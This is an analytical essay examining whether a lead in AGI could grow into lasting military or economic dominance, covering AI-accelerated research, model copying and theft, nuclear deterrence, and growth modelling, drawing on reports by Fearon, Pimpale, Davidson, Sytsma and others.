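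Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies have no standard method for measuring how much of the work AI leads, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. The index could therefore rise a long way before the pace of research changed dramatically, with most of the gain coming as it neared 100 percent. This calculation leaves out AI's help on tasks that people lead, which may be considerable.

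Anthropic found that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's November estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with that. Staff surveys cannot settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also criticized the report's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

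Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Their condition is:

(software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of software progress) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They set the first term at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent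 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent a point. Anthropic's models rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at the company reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Meeting the condition would have required a gain of more than ninefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. They also think the return is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

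*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is less reassuring. It treats gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability as separate sources of feedback. Its central estimates are 1.07 for the returns to efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the returns to capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both estimates are high enough for an explosion, but the intervals are wide enough that the data are also compatible with progress that fizzles out. The efficiency estimate is barely above one, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

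In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. The simulation includes the effect of a richer economy paying for more research. Six years is also long enough for a rival to copy a great deal.

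The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could soon improve rapidly at things a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, without improving as fast at messier work. A country could then pull far ahead in software and mathematics but gain much less in manufacturing or military planning. If the acceleration were broad, however, they warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

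It may be impossible to tell in advance whether a small lead will grow or be copied away. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out, and that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Ord's mathematics also shows that a process can grow slowly for a while and explode later, or the reverse, so short-term measurements cannot settle whether it will explode. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet the claim that a lead of a few months will grow by itself.

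### How followers catch up

Reproducing a result is usually cheaper than discovering it. Each advance at the frontier tends to need a much larger increase in chips and data than the one before. A follower can skip the approaches that failed and learn from the leader's model, which is why *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument that catching up is easier than pushing ahead.

Published research is the most common way for a lead to disappear. Even a company that keeps its methods secret lets rivals know that a new kind of model works when it demonstrates one. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it was made. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. Staff who change employers also take knowledge with them, as when former OpenAI employees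 founded Anthropic. Such moves do more to even out the American companies than to help China, but they mean that several companies have to protect the same secrets.

Distillation, or training on the outputs of another company's model, lets a rival learn from the model without knowing how the developer built it. The outputs contain some of what the leader spent heavily to learn, and the rival gets them for the price of a customer account. But distillation shortens the rival's lag without eliminating it, because the rival can't start until it has access to the model, and imitation alone is unlikely to take it past the leader.

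Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, could erase a lead overnight. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without training it. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that AI companies cannot currently prevent such theft by a state. On a common five-level scale of security, where level five means withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states, observers generally put the companies at two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could raise them to four or five. The thief would still need people who can run and improve the model, and China has them.

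### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues cite this as a reason to hope that the spread of the technology will keep power in check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

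Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so these figures give a rough idea of how far China is behind. But they cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies use new models internally before releasing them, which makes their real lead longer than the public one, though Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would shorten it. Followers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, in which case similar scores would hide a larger difference in ability.

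Even so, a lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the one to two years that Anthropic hopes for. The sprinters' argument requires either a much longer lag in the future or progress so fast that a four-month lead is enough. The measured lags are not evidence against the second possibility, because they come from a period when people still directed most AI research.

### Ways of protecting a lead

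Advocates of all-out investment know that rivals copy. Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter of *Situational Awareness* to securing the laboratories, and he wanted to protect the ideas behind new models as well as the weights. Strong security could in principle prevent copying, but it takes years to build, and a company that starts in the middle of an intelligence explosion will be too late. It also slows researchers down if they cannot talk freely to colleagues or use convenient software. A country that is serious about keeping a lead would therefore have to accept some delay before it went all out.

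Export controls on chips protect a lead even if a rival steals the leader's software, because the rival still needs chips to run it. Ord notes that the size of an automated workforce is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A rival that copies the leader's model but has half as many chips therefore gets a workforce half the size.

In a simple model, that difference has large effects. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model twelve months before T, so that the two are equal, but has half as many chips and therefore improves half as fast from any given level. Eleven months later the leader is ahead by a factor of 6.5, more than the factor of five that a four-month head start gave in the earlier example. Under steady exponential growth, with the leader doubling every four months and the rival every eight, the factor would be about 2.6. If computing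 power matters this much, chip controls can protect a lead even when security fails.

However, the argument depends heavily on this assumption. Controls are most useful if computing power limits progress, but in that case an intelligence explosion is also less likely. If software can improve quickly on few chips, an explosion is more likely but controls give less protection. Sprinters sometimes write as though they could count on both an explosion and the full protection of controls. Smuggling, access to foreign data centers and China's attempt to build its own chip industry all weaken the controls. The leader also has to keep adding chips at home, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

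The leader can also keep its best models to itself. Rivals cannot distill a model they have no access to, and they may not know what it can do, though they could still steal it. If a company uses a model internally for six months and an open competitor appears four months after its release, the total lag is ten months. Anthropic has already held back the models behind its recent acceleration. Withholding models for longer becomes expensive, because customers and investors pay for the next generation of chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more money, which buys the computing power to produce better AI. A government could replace the lost revenue, which is one of the better arguments for public investment.

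Together these measures could plausibly extend a lead from a few months to a year or more, especially if they were in place beforehand. They are fairly cheap compared with an all-out effort to build AGI, and a country that doubts the idea of an intelligence explosion could still adopt them.

### How large the lead would have to be

A lead that survives may still be too small to give its holder much power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe progress as a series of capability levels. They think the leader may need to be many levels ahead to dominate its rivals, for example at level 30 when they are at level 15. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's models, but not one whose AI is nearly as good. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that, at some level, being one level ahead is enough.

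The authors use these numbers only as an illustration and do not define a level. If each level is a doubling, a gap of 15 is a factor of about 33,000. With steady doublings every four months, the leader would have to be five years ahead to have that gap. On the curve that goes to infinity at T, a four-month lead reaches that factor about five minutes before T, which is far less time than it takes to train a model. On Ord's curve, where the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the same lead takes 28 months to reach that factor, and AI would by then be improving by 280 percent a month.

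A small lead could most plausibly grow through a large, lasting speed-up in AI progress. If progress became ten times as fast, with doublings every 12 days, a follower six months behind would be 15 doublings behind. Chan and colleagues' calculation suggests that a tenfold speed-up could come within about a year and a half of full automation, if no bottleneck prevented it. The leader would then have to maintain that pace for six months without its rival stealing the weights or learning the leader's methods. The companies' current security would probably not be good enough to prevent this.

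## Whether AGI could give military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

A country that pulls far ahead in AI still has to turn its lead into military power, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Each is restrained by the other's secure second strike, meaning the ability to destroy an attacker's cities with the nuclear weapons that survive a first strike. An American force with far better drones and cyberweapons than China's might win every battle and still fail to prevent a nuclear strike on Los Angeles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence therefore matters more than its effect on economies or conventional forces.

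An attacker with AGI could escape retaliation in two ways. It could destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a disarming strike, or it could shoot down nearly all the missiles the rival launched. Success at one makes the other easier, since missile defenses only have to stop whatever survives the strike. But partial success is of little use to a government unwilling to lose even a few cities.

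### How superintelligence might disarm a rival

Most discussions of military AGI leave out nuclear deterrence, as Goldstein and Salib complain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). Aschenbrenner is an exception. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. Better sensors and analysis would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and superhuman hackers would cripple much of the enemy's military. He thinks a country with a lead of a couple of years could destroy its rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

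*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considers a case in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the point expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it covers only research. A navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

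### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost over 3,000. He attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with a longer range at night and in dust storms.

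Aschenbrenner's choice of period fits his forecast. If military research runs ten times as fast as it used to, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to 20 to 30 years of technology at the old pace. But a lead of four months is equivalent to only a little over three years, and armed forces often go to war with equipment much older than that. His suggestion that "mere months" could be decisive relies on a separate claim, for which the Gulf War is no evidence. The claim is that the first superintelligences might be so good at hacking, or at designing drones and diseases, that they could overwhelm an enemy before anyone had deployed them widely.

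The political scientist Stephen Biddle had offered a different explanation of the war in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He argued that technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi errors. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and posted too few lookouts, so American tank crews with better sights surprised them in exposed positions. A more skillful army with the same outdated equipment would have done much better. If Biddle is right, the value of a technological lead depends heavily on the opponent's competence, and measures of AI progress don't show how competent China's military is.

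A bigger difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could tolerate some Iraqi missiles getting through, and some did, because they carried conventional warheads. Aschenbrenner's more recent example has the same weakness. He says that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. That is an almost perfect defense against conventional warheads, but if the warheads had been nuclear, the three missiles that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions.

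### Why better weapons may not be enough

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy, and before 1945 it would have been helpless against a determined great power. Now its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and thousands of additional American warheads do not change that.

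Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side wins. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is losing. Even if an AGI made its owner ten times richer and its army ten times better, the rival could still raise the risk of nuclear war.

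Fearon then considers how AGI might take that ability away. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by physically separating them from outside networks (air-gapping). Countries already do this to a large extent and could be stricter about it. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are rather primitive. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and missiles can fly with electronics like those of the 1950s. Even if hackers cut a government off from its missiles, the cutoff would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

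A defender can guard against prediction by making some choices at random. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI, however capable, can work out the choice beforehand, because the information does not exist yet. A navy could set its submarines' patrol routes in the same way. This would stop an AI from deducing where a submarine was going to be, though a sensor directly above the submarine could still detect it.

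A nuclear-armed rival could also get around missile defenses by delivering bombs in other ways. Smugglers get large volumes of drugs into the United States despite great efforts to stop them, and Fearon thinks a desperate nuclear power might smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a warhead very long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships cannot hunt them.

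Some of these options are much worse than others. A government that hid bombs in its rival's harbors might start the war it was trying to deter if anyone found one. Still, the attacker would have to defeat all of these options, including those it had not heard of.

### Sensors and decoys

Submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest targets, and AI would help most by finding them. This requires sensor fusion, which combines readings from many satellites, microphones and radars into one picture of where everything is. Edward Geist argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI advances are unlikely to make a disarming strike possible. As Fearon reports the argument, some problems of this kind are computationally intractable, meaning that no physically possible computer could solve them with the information available. The defender can also make the problem harder at will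 with decoys and other deception, probably with the help of its own AI. If each of 200 launchers travels with nine convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has 2,000 targets.

Fearon calls Geist's claim stronger than his own, and it is probably too strong to rest the whole case on. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest instances, and the problem posed by a real fleet on a given day may be easier. An attacker could also settle for an approximate answer, though for a disarming strike it would have to be extraordinarily good.

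### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive (200 × 0.01). The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the attacker faces about an 87 percent chance of some retaliation.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
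|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

To be 99 percent sure of a clean strike, the attacker could miss no more than about one launcher in 20,000. A missile shield helps. If each launcher held a single missile and the shield stopped nine in ten, the attacker would move from the second row of the table to the third. This calculation doesn't hold for submarines, because one submarine can carry many warheads. If a submarine with 100 warheads survived, about ten would get through the same shield.

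This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, but in reality many would have a common cause. A flaw in the attacker's software, for example, might blind all its sensors at once. In the extreme case, there is a 99 percent chance that the attack destroys every launcher and a 1 percent chance that it destroys none. The average number of survivors is still two, but the chance of destroying all 200 launchers rises from 13 percent to 99 percent. If the attack fails, all 200 can fire. Correlation can therefore make an attack look much more attractive to a leader willing to gamble, while making its failure far worse.

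This is also why nuclear powers spread their weapons across different kinds of launcher. Suppose the defender has submarines, trucks and silos, and the attack on each kind has a 10 percent chance of failing for a reason specific to that kind. Even if nothing else goes wrong, all three attacks succeed only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). A cyberattack on the command system is dangerous to the defender because it could disable every kind of launcher at once.

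No government could know which of these calculations applied to it. An attacker can test an interceptor or a tracking satellite many times to estimate how often it works, but it cannot rehearse destroying every Chinese launcher within a few minutes, so it would discover a shared fault only during the attack. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn. An AGI could run better simulations than people can, but simulations rest on assumptions, and its owners would have trouble telling whether its forecast of an unprecedented attack was accurate or badly misleading. If a president relied on the forecast and it was wrong, the United States could lose several cities.

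### Whether a leader could outbuild its rival's defenses

The most detailed answer to this skepticism is Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike has to do several very difficult things at once. But he thinks cost rather than physics has prevented one, and that AI could remove that obstacle by the mid-2030s.

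In Pimpale's plan, radar satellites would search for submarines by the wakes they leave on the surface when moving, which radar can detect in some conditions. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. The radar satellites would also track mobile launchers. To hit silos before they could fire, the attacker could launch missiles from submarines on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit would shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles need smaller warheads. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral restraints on attempting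 it.

The economic part of the argument concerns the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to counter each extra weapon the other builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, even a defender several times richer than the attacker can't afford to keep up. The ratio reverses if AI automates most of the design and management work and cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million. The country that lags in AI would then spend more on decoys, additional submarines and new silos than its rival would spend to counter them.

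The accounts of the two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest that a hundredfold cut is very ambitious. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and finance, legal work and other administration about another fifth. If AI did all of that for free, the 31 to 51 percent spent on production and launches would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach even the tenfold cut that Pimpale generally predicts, production costs would have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths as well. He gives reasons why they might. For example, an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, and the rest is mostly testing and engineering. But suppliers would have to make these savings too, not just the companies that assemble the rockets.

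Pimpale's reversal also depends on the other side having much worse AI. If Chinese companies were only four to seven months behind, China's engineering would soon get cheaper too. If both prices fell tenfold, the ratio between them would stay the same. The leader would need to keep a large lead for the years it takes to deploy large numbers of satellites and interceptors, and its rival would be watching every launch. The United States does not expect to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028.

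Rivals have also started to respond to lesser threats than AGI. CGSR (2026), a research center at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, notes in a workshop summary that Russia and China have spent well over a decade adapting their nuclear forces so that they can retaliate despite improving American precision weapons and missile defenses. Leaders in both countries think the balance is moving in their favor. A country that began an AGI-driven building program would therefore face opponents with a head start on countermeasures.

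Disarming one rival is not enough to dominate the world. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts a country as having a decisive strategic advantage only if it can disable the arsenals of all other states simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. The United States would therefore have to disable Russia's weapons as well as China's. If each strike independently had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that both would succeed is 81 percent.

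### What superintelligence might change

Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and his argument is weaker for the most capable systems, as he admits in an imagined exchange of moves. If AGI hacks the command system, the defender can disconnect it. If AGI then brainwashes or blackmails the officers who run it, he is "not sure what could be done", though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. He objects that anyone who assumes AGI can do whatever physics allows can invent endless threats, and that nobody can make policy against all of them.

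This is a fair objection to how people often argue about superintelligence, but it does not show that the threats are impossible. According to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a superintelligence might well produce a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defenses and disables an enemy's command systems. Aschenbrenner also allows for completely new technology, including a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

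Some of Fearon's points would hold up better than others against a superintelligence. It still could not predict a coin toss or stop seawater from blurring the sound of a submarine's engine. His doubts about whether thousands of machines and people could all do the right thing at once are more vulnerable, because they come from experience of human engineering. His argument roughly supports his view in the body of the chapter that a successful disarming strike is "not likely", but not his stronger conclusion that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution.

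The distinction between AGI and superintelligence again matters to the decision whether to sprint. There is a good case that human-level AI, even in enormous numbers, would not defeat a well-designed nuclear force in a few months. Nobody has made a comparably good case that AI far beyond human ability could or could not do so.

### What fear of disarmament would do

A state may act on the fear of being disarmed even if it never is. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Pimpale expects governments that come to doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, leave themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. They might also sabotage the leading country's AI program or even attack it with military strikes, the most escalatory option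 CNAS examines, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026).

Goldstein and Salib describe countermeasures that would work partly because they are dangerous. A country that feared AI-guided assassination could give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. A weak state might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping the prospect of nuclear winter would frighten everyone. Missile defenses couldn't stop this because the bombs would never be launched. All these measures raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war, and the country with the best AI would be as exposed to one as any other.

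Governments are already making milder changes to their nuclear forces for other reasons. The Arms Control Association quotes a Chinese policy document on improving "strategic early warning", rapid response and the survivability of nuclear forces. The Pentagon claims that China is also moving towards launching a counterstrike on warning, but the document does not confirm this. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), published in the association's magazine, describes the United States, China and Russia all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

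Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike merely because AI had improved the odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if the country with the lead still couldn't win one.

### Military power short of dominance

Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war for. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI could win proxy wars and other limited conflicts much more often, and might start more of them. If China got AGI first, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose the ability "to police the globe."

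Fearon worries about Taiwan, because better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack. Missiles already threaten those forces, and he thinks dispersing and hiding the forces would help protect them, as it does nuclear weapons. He guesses that AGI will favor the defender in conventional war once several countries have it, since attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them. Cyberattacks might also make everyone less willing to start a complicated operation, if no commander could be sure that his own systems would work. The exception would be a country that could disable its enemy's communications while keeping its own secure. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic, but he accepts that it could give the country a great advantage for a while.

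Even this kind of advantage takes time to build. An AI might design a superb drone swarm in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make the drones, and officers would have to work out how to use them and train their units. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. A country with slightly worse AI could gain a military advantage if its military bureaucracy moved faster.

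CNAS takes a similar view in its August 2026 study, which assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives. It expects AGI to shift power between the United States and China in five ways, including through new military capabilities, but concludes that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS accepts that the conversion might sometimes fail altogether. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that wonder weapons would give whoever could deploy them a significant advantage in war, but that powerful states would still face several of the old constraints, and perhaps worse ones, when they tried to turn military strength into the political results they wanted.

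## Whether AGI could give economic dominance

A country could also become dominant without fighting anyone, if its economy grew until all the others were tiny by comparison. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots can do physical work. He expects that within a decade at most, the leading countries' output would "trounce" that of the countries behind. The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output, so to dominate this way it would have to grow much faster than everyone else for years.

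### From copied labor to robot factories

An economy today cannot quickly get more workers, because each one takes about twenty years to raise and train. But a company with an AI that can do an engineer's job can run as many copies as it has chips for, and use the copies' earnings to buy more chips. An economy can then use its output to produce more labor, which produces more output, so growth can keep speeding up.

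Software can't do physical work, so the argument also depends on robots. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would then double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. The estimate is based on input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses doublings as fast as once a week, along with the limits that natural resources would set.

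These estimates show how fast machines could reproduce if little else slowed them down. An input-output table records what a steel mill buys, but not how long a new mine waits for a permit. If output doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about a thousand times today's level, which would take vast amounts of energy and metal unless the machines used them far more efficiently. In a technical note from the foundation Coefficient Giving, the size of any takeoff depends on whether land, energy, materials or other inputs that can't be manufactured run short.

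History gives little support for growth this fast. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about explosive growth, one side points out that the American economy has grown at around 2 percent a year for more than a century, with little visible change when electricity, modern chemistry and computers arrived. The other side replies that those inventions did not substitute for human labor in general, and that an AI that did could raise growth substantially, at least for a while.

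### Thirty percent a year

Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output grows at 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. Its share of world output after t years, s, follows from:

s / (1 − s) = (1/3) × 1.26^t

The country passes half of world output in the fifth year. It reaches about 77 percent after ten years and 90 percent after about fourteen. Other assumptions give very different results:

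| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after ten years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 77% | 14 |
| 100% | 3% | over 99% | 5 |
| 30% | 20% | 43% | 41 |
| 30% | 3% for two years, then 30% | 35% | never |
| 6.8% | 3% | 32% | 91 |

The second row uses the yearly doubling from the input-output tables. The last row adds 3.8 percentage points to ordinary growth, which is the gain from AI agents that RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* found in its simulations for 2025 to 2045. The first row requires a gain of 27 points, about seven times as large.

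The third and fourth rows weaken the sprinters' case the most, because in both AGI still causes extraordinary growth and only the amount other countries share changes. If everyone else starts growing at 30 percent a year two years after the leader does, the leader's share of world output stops rising at 35 percent. With a delay of four to seven months, roughly the measured lag of the best open AI models, it would stop at 26 to 28 percent. The leader would need a head start of nearly five years to reach half of world output.

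A country can copy a model much faster than it can build power plants and robot factories, so its economy might lag further behind than its AI does. A short version of a RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, stresses this difference. DeepSeek appeared to match American models in January 2025, which showed that AI capabilities could converge but didn't show that economies would.

The calculation also values everything at fixed prices. If robots make machinery very cheap while copper and farmland stay scarce, the countries that own the copper and farmland will get a larger share of world income than of physical output.

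### Trade and copying

Tom Davidson examines the assumption about other countries' growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with a world in which every country has AGI and none of them trade. Growth then depends on a country's own output, so the larger economy grows faster even if it didn't have AGI first. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, the larger starts out growing at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 2.5 percent, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The larger economy is then three times the size of the smaller after ten years, five times after fifteen and 21 times after nineteen.

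Trade weakens this result because countries that trade grow as a bloc. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks AGI could bring the United States above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent. (An eightfold increase in the ratio of American to foreign output would turn 25:75 into 200:75, or 73 percent.) But Britain did not have a competitor only a few months behind it with nearly the same machines.

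A country that produced more than half of world output would still find it expensive to stop trading. No country makes advanced chips by itself. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, and without it America would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a government might accept that if growth was fast enough to make up the loss quickly, or might end trade gradually.

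The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI's labor abroad. For example, an American AI might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies some of their most profitable sales and accept lower growth at home. Davidson concludes, with low confidence, that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

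A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that an intelligence explosion would move faster than spying, leaks and imitation, which happen at human speed. The commenter argues that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. This is a good answer to ordinary espionage but a weaker one to trade, because a foreign company that rents the leader's AI can use it to study and copy the leader's products faster than humans could. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep its best AI at home and sell only what it was willing to have copied.

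Davidson thinks a bloc is more likely than a single country to make that effort. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they could extend existing chip controls. The United States would then have to share AGI with its allies, so the economic winner would be an alliance rather than the first country to build AGI.

### When a temporary lead becomes a lasting one

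The fullest attempt to model the problem comes from the economist Tobias Sytsma. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the full RAND report, follows a leading bloc and a following one. They differ in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Both gaps tend to shrink as the follower catches up, but they also feed each other, because better AI gets more use and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. If chips are plentiful, investment responds quickly and there is no intelligence explosion, the lead fades when:

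(rate at which the quality gap shrinks) × (rate at which the usage gap shrinks) > (effect of usage on quality) × (effect of quality on usage)

The lead grows if the product of the two effects is larger than the product of the rates at which the two gaps shrink. In one of his illustrations, both gaps shrink at 25 percent a year and the effects are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1. The effects multiply to 0.005 and the rates to 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps shrink at 20 percent a year but both effects are 0.9. The effects multiply to 0.81, about twenty times the 0.04 for the rates, so the lead grows without an intelligence explosion.

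Sytsma ran the full model, which also includes chip shortages and slow investment, 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 percent of those runs included an intelligence explosion. If the blocs start equal, reaching that gap takes a growth advantage of about 26 percent a year, almost the same as in the 30-against-3 example. A leader that far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on AI hardware, which would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

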